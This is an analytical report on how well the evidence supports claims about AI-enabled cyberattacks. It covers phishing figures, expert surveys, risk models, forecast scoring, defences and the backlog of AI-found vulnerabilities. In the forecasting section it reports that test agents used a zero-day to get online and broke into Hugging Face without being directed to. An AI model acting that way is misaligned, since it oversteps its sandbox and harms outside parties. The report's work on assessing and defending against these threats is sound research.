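| Boutemeur and colleagues, summary | Observed social engineering worldwide | The footnote, and the limit to emails |
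| KnowBe4, post of October 2025 | The same, as a quotation | Its own role as the source |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Social engineering worldwide | "Reportedly" and "observed" |
| CADE | Social engineering incidents globally | Any sign in the sentence that this is somebody's claim |

The biggest change came between the chapter and the summary of ENISA's own report. Data from an email filter can't show how often criminals use AI in phone calls or on fake websites. The word "reportedly" indicated that the figure was someone else's, but the summary didn't name the source. Readers who find the number on both ENISA's and KnowBe4's websites may therefore think that two organisations measured it independently.

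The original figure is also hard to assess. In its press release, KnowBe4 wrote that 82.6 percent of the emails it analysed "exhibited some use of AI".

Neither the release nor the report explains what counts as use or how the company detected it. In 2023, Chapman wrote that detection tools often need at least 250 characters of text and would fail or be unreliable on 71.4 percent of phishing emails. KnowBe4 has since bought Egress, and Chapman introduces the 2025 report.

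The two positions are compatible. The average phishing email in the 2025 data had 1,058 characters, and a detector can estimate the share of AI-written emails in a large collection without being sure about any single one. But this requires knowing the detector's error rates. A detector that flags every AI-written email and half of the human-written ones would flag 82.6 percent of emails when the true share was about 65 percent.

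KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* describes how researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, measured their detector's false alarms. They ran it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that in April 2025 AI generated about 51 percent of spam, but only about 14 percent of emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Because the two shares differ so much, a single percentage for all social engineering would mean little even if someone had measured it.

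### What 272 experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from many countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously with reasons, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided the probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

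If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the average expert gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical countermeasures, five risks stay above 10 percent, including "weapons and cyberattacks". This category covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as malware, so the study has no separate figure for cyberattacks. It is a misreading to cite it as evidence that experts see a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack.

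The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and it would narrow if more experts took part, even if all of them were wrong. Saeri and colleagues note that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel may also be more worried than other specialists, since people who see AI as dangerous have more reason to complete three rounds of questions about its risks. Many of the panellists became co-authors of the paper.

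A single unsupported belief about present losses could decide an expert's answer. Suppose a panellist thinks that attacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to more than $100 billion, so a panellist who counts the total would consider a catastrophe certain even if AI never improves. The FBI's figure for losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 was about $893 million, less than a twentieth of that annual estimate. The FBI's figure covers only complaints to one country's police, so $20 billion worldwide isn't absurd. But to support that estimate, the panellist would need to know the total losses, the share of attacks that involved AI and how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

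Averaging this answer with 271 others doesn't test whether it is correct. When panellists exchange reasons, the others might notice that the evidence is weak, or they might adopt the number themselves. A Delphi study is a good way to learn which risks experts would put first and where they disagree, but measuring harm requires records of harm, such as insurance claims and investigation findings.

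### How guesses become dollar figures

Risk models calculate losses from experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues built models for nine kinds of attack, each multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports and past cases. Then they asked experts how these estimates would change if an AI model reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gave a best estimate and a range. A computer repeatedly drew a random value from each range and multiplied the values, producing a spread of possible yearly losses.

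Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The language models' estimates were close to the human experts' on probabilities, but often showed much less uplift on quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates also expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI. Agreement between the two groups is weak confirmation because the language models were probably trained on the same reports that the experts had read.

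The models suggest that the AI systems of 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, which is harder with a phrase such as "elevated risk".

Cybench, one of the inputs, can no longer measure progress because Mythos Preview completed all of its tasks in April 2026. A forecast based on it alone would miss any progress since then.

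Small errors in such models multiply. Suppose a phishing attack has five steps, and each succeeds half the time. The whole attack then succeeds in 3.1 percent of attempts. An expert who puts every step at 60 percent gets 7.8 percent, and one who puts every step at 40 percent gets 1.0 percent. If the first expert also puts the number of attempts and the loss per victim at twice their true values, and the second puts both at half, the first expert's estimate of total harm is about 120 times the second's.

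Independent errors would partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, all five are too high only once in 32 times. But experts who have read the same alarming report, or the same dismissive one, will tend to err in the same direction at every step. Drawing thousands of random values can't reveal a mistake the experts share.

The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the whole attack succeeds in about 30 percent of attempts, almost ten times the 3 percent found by multiplying the averages.

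A Bayesian network can handle this. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the facts leading to it. In the example, the attacker's skill would lead to all five steps. When an analyst sees the first step succeed, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the chance of success at the next step rises to 82 percent.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to decide when an AI model poses too much risk. They criticise AI companies for setting many of their limits by capability alone, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. Microsoft, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers but doesn't quantify it. The AI company Magic is more specific. One of its limits is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker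 pays to find new zero-days.

For phishing, Jackson and colleagues separate the effects of better writing, better targeting, automation and greater volume, and include the defences that AI makes possible. This lets researchers replace guesses one at a time with measurements, such as a click rate from a controlled trial. Until they do, the network only combines opinions in a more orderly way. It also offers little independent support for the Delphi results, because Murray and four of the Bayesian paper's six authors also co-wrote the Delphi study.

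### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anyone can check a forecast after its date has passed, provided that the forecaster stated what would count as success. Few forecasts about AI and cyberattacks meet that condition:

| Forecast | Events up to early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still called AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain | Nobody can score it |
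| NCSC, May 2025: AI would almost certainly lead to more frequent and intense attacks in the period to 2027 | The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 | Right direction so far, with no size to check |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 | Google described a fully automated attack in November 2026 | Probably too low |
| KnowBe4, March 2025: grouping phishing emails into campaigns to detect them would become impossible by 2027 | Proofpoint was still following one gang's emails in November 2026 | Probably too high |

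The 2024 forecast had a deadline, but the agency didn't specify how to identify AI's part in any increase in attacks, which could have had many causes. The 2025 forecast of more attacks has the same weakness, and the agency that made it also supplied the main evidence for it. The public list of AI hacking incidents also suggests an increase, with more than twice as many cases by mid-November 2026 as in all of 2025, but people may have become better at noticing them.

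The forecast about automated attacks is more informative because it could turn out to be wrong. On the agency's scale, "unlikely" means roughly a 25 to 35 percent chance, so one attack doesn't prove that the judgement was unreasonable. The word "advanced" is also open to argument, since the hackers Google described left noisy traces. But in July OpenAI's test agents had used a zero-day to get online and then broken into Hugging Face, a target nobody had chosen for them. Criminals weren't running these agents, but the break-in showed that the technical obstacle had been overcome sooner than the agency expected.

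The Brier score is one way to score a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster calls 30 percent likely should still happen. Judging a forecaster fairly takes dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes.

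Extrapolating a trend would have produced a larger underestimate. If AISI's time horizons had kept doubling every 4.7 months from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a model in April 2026 would have managed exercises that take an expert about 40 minutes. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six exercises that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI hadn't promised that the trend would continue, and six exercises is a small sample, but a forecast of 40 minutes would have been too low by a factor of at least ten.

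### The "limited window" as a forecast

In an open letter published on 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other companies predicted that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated". They also warned that defenders have "a limited window" to prepare. The text is in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

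Journalists both overstated and understated this forecast. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations "now only have months to prepare", although the signatories had said when attacks would increase, not when the window would close. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) wrote that attackers "may soon" use the technology for sophisticated attacks, which is weaker than predicting that such attacks will become far more common.

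Almost nothing could refute the letter's prediction. The signatories didn't say how many attacks there were in August, how many would count as "far more widespread" or when the coming months end. If attacks don't increase, they can also reply that defenders acted in time.

Counting attempts as well as break-ins would solve much of that last problem. Better passwords and faster software updates may keep attackers out, but they don't stop most attackers from trying. Researchers could compare organisations that followed the letter's advice with similar ones that didn't. If AI-assisted attempts rise in both groups but break-ins rise only among those that didn't follow the advice, the forecast was right and the advice probably helped. If attempts rise in neither group, the forecast was wrong.

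A testable version might be that a fixed group of incident-response companies will find evidence of AI use in at least twice as large a share of their cases between September 2026 and February 2027 as in the previous six months. The companies would have to use the same methods and standard of proof in both periods, so that better detection isn't mistaken for more attacks.

The evidence so far supports half of the prediction. The marked rise reported by the NCSC began within weeks of the letter, and the Swiss and Google cases followed in November. But the agency found that the attacks used no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. These findings count against the "far more sophisticated" part of the prediction, at least for most attacks in the first three months.

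The window also needs a definition. It could be said to close when anyone can download a model that can take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, as GPT-6 Astra did in December. Defenders would then lose the advantage of having such models while most criminals don't. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, the window would close during 2027. If no downloadable model can take over the network by the end of that year, defenders will have had more time than the letter implied.

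## Whether the recommended defences fit the threat

If defenders have only until some time in 2027 to prepare, how they use that time matters. An assessment can describe a threat correctly and still recommend a defence that wouldn't stop it, and a badly argued assessment can contain good advice.

### Four questions for any recommendation

A reader can check a recommendation by asking:

1. Which step of the attack does it block?
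2. What evidence shows that it blocks this step?
3. Who has the money and staff to carry it out?
4. Would it be good advice even if attackers had no AI?

Readers can't judge which step of an attack a defence would block unless they know how the attack would work. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) recounts a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police.

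It is safest to follow advice that would be good even without AI, because it doesn't depend on how much attackers use AI. If AI is the only reason for a recommendation, it can still be right, but it needs good evidence about the threat as well as the defence.

| Recommendation | Step it blocks | Evidence | Who can afford it | Good advice without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | An employee clicks on a link | A large trial found a very small effect | Most organisations, though it takes up staff time | Only if it works better than in the trial |
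| A login that resists fake pages | The intruder uses a stolen password | By design, the fake page captures nothing that works on the real site | Most organisations | Yes |
| Fast software updates | The intruder exploits a known flaw | The WannaCry worm of 2017 couldn't infect updated computers | Organisations that know what software they run | Yes, but AI makes delay more dangerous |
| Keeping administrators' passwords off ordinary computers | The intruder spreads through the network | By design, the first computer holds nothing useful to steal | Organisations with competent IT staff | Yes |
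| AI that sorts security alerts | None by itself, since somebody still has to act on the alert | Good results in simulations, little from real networks | Organisations that already monitor their networks | Yes, if it is accurate |
| AI that searches for unknown flaws | The intruder exploits a flaw that nobody has fixed | Many real flaws found, far fewer confirmed fixes | Large software companies, while volunteers struggle to process the results | Yes, but the need is greater when attackers can search too |

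### A trial of phishing training

Of the six defences, phishing training has the best evidence, and that evidence is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Four of the five groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link, while the control group saw only an error message.

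Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 percent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 percent of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but of little practical use, because an attacker often needs only one victim. If the attacker writes to 20 employees and each decides independently, training lowers the chance of at least one click from 95 percent to 92 percent.

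The choice of email affected how many people were fooled far more than the training did. A fake request to reset an Outlook password fooled about 2 percent of people, but a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy fooled about 31 percent. An attacker whose AI writes more tempting emails could easily cancel out the benefit of the training.

The effect was weak partly because few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent. Those who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway.

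Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had just taken the centre's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it more than a year earlier. KnowBe4, the vendor behind the 82.6 percent figure for AI phishing, supplied the course. The comparison was not randomised, and the course could still have a small lasting effect on everyone. The American health department recommends both annual training and monthly fake phishing campaigns to medium and large healthcare organisations, although the evidence for either is poor.

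Employees can also help by reporting suspicious emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training employees after they clicked on a phishing email didn't make them more resistant and may have made them less so. But their reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of extra work. After the first report, a company can delete the email from everyone else's inbox, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

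### The MIT paper's advice

The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper, which attributed 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI, ends with recommendations for defenders. To judge them, it helps to know how a ransomware attack usually unfolds. According to Hutchins' MalwareTech post, the intruder first takes over one computer or account and searches it for an administrator's login details. The intruder can then use those details to gain control of the network and encrypt most of its machines.

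Five of the measures that Siegel and colleagues recommend sound especially advanced:

- *Self-healing software* notices that part of it has failed or changed, and repairs or replaces that part. It might undo some of the damage, but it wouldn't stop someone who logs in with an administrator's password. The paper's source is a bank's 2021 announcement that it was the first buyer of such software, which is no evidence that the software has stopped an attack.
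- *Self-driving networks* reroute traffic and change their own rules without waiting for an administrator. Such a network could in principle cut off an infected computer. However, the source is a 2022 article about mobile networks "beyond 5G", and few ransomware victims operate one.
- *AI-driven zero trust* fits the threat best. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the network, and the AI version uses a model to help decide which requests are suspicious. This makes one stolen account much less useful. But the checks would do most of that work without AI, and they are expensive to set up throughout an old network.
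- *Moving-target defence* keeps changing addresses and settings so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. This slows down scanning. But employees' computers still have to find the file server, and an intruder using an employee's account can find it the same way.
- *Automated risk quantification* estimates how much money a company could lose to attacks. It blocks no step, although it could help a company choose between defences. The source is a post by Safe Security, where two of the authors work, about its own product. A company that fed the paper's 80 percent figure into such a tool would probably spend its money on the wrong things.

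Siegel and colleagues write that AI-driven products "address all steps" of an attack, but they don't say which products address which steps or what the products cost. They acknowledge that many defenders lack the resources, but still advise them to adopt AI promptly.

The paper's recommendation to install updates automatically is better advice. The paper notes that many attacks exploit missing updates, wrong settings and stolen passwords. Automatic updates would block a common way in, and they are equally sensible whether or not ransomware gangs use AI.

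### Can AI win a race against the clock?

In the post, Hutchins attacks the idea of fighting AI with AI, mainly in the form of the AI-run security operations centre. In an ordinary centre, a team watches for alerts and decides which ones are serious, a job known as triage. Vendors argue that attackers now move at "machine speed", so only AI can keep up.

Hutchins replies by comparing how fast intruders move with how fast organisations respond. CrowdStrike put the average breakout time for 2025 at 29 minutes. To contain an intrusion, an organisation has to notice the alert, judge it, agree on a response, disconnect the affected machines and lock the stolen accounts. If the work after triage takes 30 minutes, the average intruder breaks out before being contained, even if the AI triages the alert instantly. In many companies this work takes days, because the people who see the alert aren't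 allowed to disconnect anything.

The argument is right about the average intruder but underrates the benefit against slower ones. Suppose ten intruders need 1, 5, 10, 15, 21, 24, 32, 40, 57 and 85 minutes to break out, which averages 29. Suppose also that people need 20 minutes for triage and 30 for containment:

| Triage | Containment | Total time | Intruders stopped before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
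| By people | By people | 50 minutes | 2 of 10 |
| By AI, instantly | By people | 30 minutes | 4 of 10 |
| By people | Automatic | 20 minutes | 6 of 10 |
| None | Automatic, as soon as the alert appears | Almost none | 10 of 10 |

Here AI triage doubles the number of intruders stopped in time, but automatic containment helps more. Hutchins points out that nearly every security product for office computers can already disconnect a machine automatically, without generative AI. He recommends this for alerts that are rarely false, such as alerts about attempts to copy stored passwords. Disconnecting a machine by mistake interrupts one employee's work for a while, but the company may lose its whole network if it misses an intrusion. Defenders can also still stop an attack after breakout, since an intruder who has reached a second machine may need hours to find the backups and encrypt everything.

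Hutchins would rather remove an intruder's route through the network than try to act faster than the intruder. When a technician logs in to an employee's computer to fix a problem, Windows may keep a scrambled form of the technician's password in memory. An intruder who copies it can often use it in place of the password. If technicians never use powerful accounts on ordinary computers, there is nothing valuable to copy, however fast the intruder is. Windows also has a feature that keeps these scrambled passwords in a protected area, and another that gives every computer a different administrator password.

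Some evidence suggests that this would also work against AI attackers. In the simulated networks of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every successful move between machines relied on login details. An organisation can also test this itself by giving a hired team an ordinary employee's computer and password and seeing whether the team can reach the backups.

Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare, and he seems to have been too confident, given the cases reported since. But he had accepted the vendors' claim for the sake of argument, so his case for removing the path doesn't depend on such attacks being rare. If AI makes intruders faster, a defence that relies on quick reactions becomes less reliable.

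Magonia's *A.I. Cybersecurity Tool Marketing* argues similarly that defenders don't need AI to detect AI-assisted attacks. An infected document still has to start a program or open an unusual connection, and security software can look for that behaviour whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. The argument holds for attacks that reuse known methods, as most reported AI-assisted attacks do.

### Where AI does help defenders

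Hutchins called the use of AI defenders a hypothesis. The best reply is that they sharply reduced attackers' success rates in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* simulations. These results support the approach, although real companies have messier networks and lose money when a defender disconnects the wrong machine.

AI could also help organisations that have nobody on duty at night. A model that misses a third of serious alerts would be a poor replacement for a good analyst, but it could be much better than no analyst. Hutchins' arithmetic doesn't count against such a model if the model can disconnect machines by itself.

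The evidence is much stronger for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in an academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that found protections that had silently stopped working. The search also led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators widely use to log in to remote machines.

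Some companies are also producing fixes faster. In an update on its partners' work, Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic supplies the model, though, and presumably chose the best examples. More patches also don't prove that customers are safer, since customers still have to install them.

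### Thousands of flaws waiting for a fix

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone has checked it, told the maintainers, written a fix and got users to install it. Much of the public effort has gone into finding flaws. Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with its partners through Project Glasswing. It also searches open-source software for flaws and keeps a public ledger of the results.

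*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of the ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

Poireault puts the fixes at less than 0.5 percent of everything found. The correct figure is 0.6 percent of 37,966, but that is the wrong denominator because most of those were unchecked candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so a fairer comparison is with the 5,083 they had been told about, of which they had fixed 4.3 percent.

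Even that was probably too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. By 30 November the company had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. So the backlog is real, but it is mainly in open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers.

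More searching won't reduce the backlog of unfixed flaws. If maintainers can fix 50 flaws a month and the number of monthly reports doubles from 500 to 1,000, they will still fix 50 at most, and probably fewer, because sorting reports also takes time. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and 15 fixes to its ledger.

Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't have enough people to check what its models find. In October it responded with a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This moves the work to people who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of the published reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are valid, but that figure covers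 many projects, and specialists had been looking for flaws in curl for years.

Including a tested fix with every report would address the bottleneck better, and AI may be able to write many of these fixes. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite work at Google and Meta in which language models wrote working fixes for flaws that automated tests had found. They thought the speed of writing fixes didn't hold back most defenders, partly because software makers had fixed 96.9 percent of one Google team's zero-day findings before the team's deadline. The flood of reports in 2026 has made that judgement out of date for many open-source projects.

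Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time before the company publishes details of a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. A good argument for this is that attackers with similar models may find the same flaw while its maintainers wait. But if a volunteer needs 60 days to fix the flaw, attackers could have the details for a month before any fix exists. Whether the change helps depends on how many projects can meet the new deadline, which the ledger could show if it recorded how long each fix took.

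### Account bans and downloadable models

When AI companies discover attackers among their users, they ban the accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 it analysed. A ban blocks the steps of an attack that require that company's model. It requires nothing from the public and can interrupt an attack already under way.

Banning an account does nothing against a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The NCSC found in the autumn that attackers already use such models. Bans can disrupt people who resell access to closed models, but an attacker who loses an account can switch to an open model that may be only a few months behind, so bans only delay such attackers.

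A laboratory that warns about open-weight models therefore can't present its account bans as the solution. Some of Anthropic's other advice fits that threat better because it works whichever model the attacker uses. According to the website Anti-Abuse, the company expects similar capabilities to spread, and it urges software makers to release updates faster and defenders to require a second proof of identity at login.

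### Organisations that can't follow the advice

In one briefing on Project Glasswing, the Cloud Security Alliance advised organisations that depend on any of 281 open-source projects to treat the flaws disclosed in them as emergencies. A bank with a large security team might manage this, but a town council with two IT workers can't, and it may not know which of those projects its software contains. The council would do better to start with the flaws that attackers already exploit. By early November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, although such counts lag behind the attacks.

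Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 percent used a second proof of identity at login. Many such organisations have escaped serious attacks because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, but that protection weakens as attacks take less effort.

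Some of these organisations have enough money for security but still miss updates. Equifax, an American credit agency, had security staff and regular audits, and one audit had found eight weaknesses in how it handled updates. In March 2017 the company learned of a serious flaw in software it used and began installing the fix within days, but missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May and stayed for 76 days, stealing records on about 148 million people.

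An AI tool that kept a list of all the company's software might have found the forgotten application. But Murphy and Stone expect such tools to reach trailing-edge organisations late, because running a model all day costs money and somebody has to fit the tool to each company's unusual mix of old and new systems. A company may also decide that an attack would cost it less than prevention, because its customers would bear much of the harm. Making the company pay for that harm might change its decision, but better advice won't.

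Hutchins' advice to "do the basics" has the same problem. Reorganising administrators' accounts costs little in software but takes skilled staff, which many of the organisations that have neglected it lack. For these organisations, the most useful recommendations are often ones that others can carry out. Software makers can ship products with safe settings and automatic updates, and a hosting company can update thousands of customers' servers at once.

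Patching depends on every supplier in the chain releasing its update. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, an encryption library, let attackers steal secrets from servers. The fix was simple, and many websites installed it quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into industrial controllers and other equipment, whose owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to release an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

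## Standards that would make assessments useful

An assessment is useful if it helps someone make a decision. Government officials and AI laboratories make different decisions, so they need different facts, and neither group learns much from the statement that AI is making cyberattacks worse.

### What officials and laboratories have to decide

To decide where to spend money and which rules to make, officials need to know how common AI-assisted attacks are, whether they are becoming more common, and how much harm a given rule would prevent. As Rescorla notes, it is hard to tell measures that are likely to work from those likely to be useless or harmful.

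Suppose a country suffers 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, and its government is considering making AI companies check the identity of anyone who uses their strongest models. The number of attacks this would prevent is the total multiplied by three shares: the share of attacks that use AI, the share of those that rely on a model the rule covers, and the share of those that attackers would abandon without the model. If these shares are 80, 50 and 5 percent, the rule prevents 20 attacks. If only the first share changes, to 30 percent, the rule prevents 7 or 8. If only the last share changes, to 50 percent, it prevents 200. The last share affects the result most in this example, but hardly anyone measures it.

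Laboratories decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Many have published thresholds meant to trigger extra precautions, and in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues collected the ones for cyberattacks. A model can reach OpenAI's "high" level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Meta's threshold is easier to test. A model meets it by automating the takeover of a company network that follows best practice, such as installing all updates and requiring two-factor authentication, either quickly or for much less than the work would cost on the black market. The $50 run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, probably meets the cost condition, but somebody would still have to decide whether a network that no security team is watching follows best practice.

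A laboratory also needs to know which safeguard changes the outcome, which it can learn by repeating a test with one safeguard switched on at a time. Suppose a model takes over a network in 16 of 20 attempts with no safeguards, in 15 with a filter on users' requests, and in 2 with a filter that blocks working exploit code. The laboratory then knows which filter to rely on. A test with every safeguard off, like AISI's, would produce only the first of these three results.

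### Standards that already exist

American intelligence agencies have had written standards for their assessments since 2007, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The standards are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, and usually called ICD 203. Analysts must distinguish information from assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They must also describe the age and possible bias of their sources, consider other explanations, and name developments that would change their judgement.

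The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper would have failed several of these tests. Its claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks depended on the assumption that a gang that uses AI uses it in every attack. Under ICD 203, the paper would have had to state that assumption and explain how its conclusion would change if the assumption were wrong. Anyone who credited AI with the whole fall in the breakout times CrowdStrike reported would have broken the rule about other explanations.

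The directive also discourages excessive caution. Analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong, so it isn't enough to write that AI's effect is uncertain. But the directive doesn't specifically require a denominator or a comparison with attacks made without AI.

ICD 203 also fixes the meaning of probability words. British government analysts have a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which the NCSC uses in its assessments:

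| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

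The scales differ enough that an author should print the number beside the word. On the American scale, "unlikely" can mean 45 percent, and few readers would guess that a "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance. But a forecast can be too vague to score even when its probability is clear, as with the NCSC's forecast of January 2024, in which "almost certainly" meant at least 95 percent.

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a gang might also say there is a 50 percent chance that it uses AI, but with low confidence. One leaked chat could move that estimate to 95 percent.

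Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework for judging the marginal risk of open models has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without these models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Show what the models add to the risk.
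5. Judge how easily defenders could cope with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some. The studies also covered different steps, which helps explain why their conclusions differed. Overall, the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

Applying the second step would have exposed a weakness in the claim that AI-written phishing emails get 4.5 times as many clicks, since that comparison probably leaves out what human experts could already do. However, the framework doesn't give its assessments an expiry date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. That was reasonable at the time, but a reader who relied on it after April 2026 would have been badly misled.

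STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers chemical and biological capability tests, but most of it would suit hacking tests too. A laboratory that follows it explains which threat a test bears on and what score would be worrying. The laboratory also describes the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation and how well people do on the same test, or explains why it has no human comparison. The 2024 study of GPT-4 and known software flaws would have fallen short because the researchers withheld their prompts. STREAM covers only tests, so it can't help with claims about what criminals are doing.

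The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, adds obligations for companies that make the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must always assess four risks, including cyberattack. Before releasing a model, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The company normally has to involve independent outside evaluators, and must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The code comes closer than the other standards to requiring that an assessment have an expiry date and name a result that would change its conclusion. But the public may see only a summary of the report, and the code doesn't apply to security vendors, think tanks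 or business schools.

### What METR could see

A company can meet every reporting rule and still be wrong, so it also matters whether outsiders can check its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the few such arguments that outsiders have examined in detail. Part of it deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Misalignment is a different subject from criminals' use of AI, but in both cases the company's argument is hard for outsiders to check because the company holds most of the evidence.

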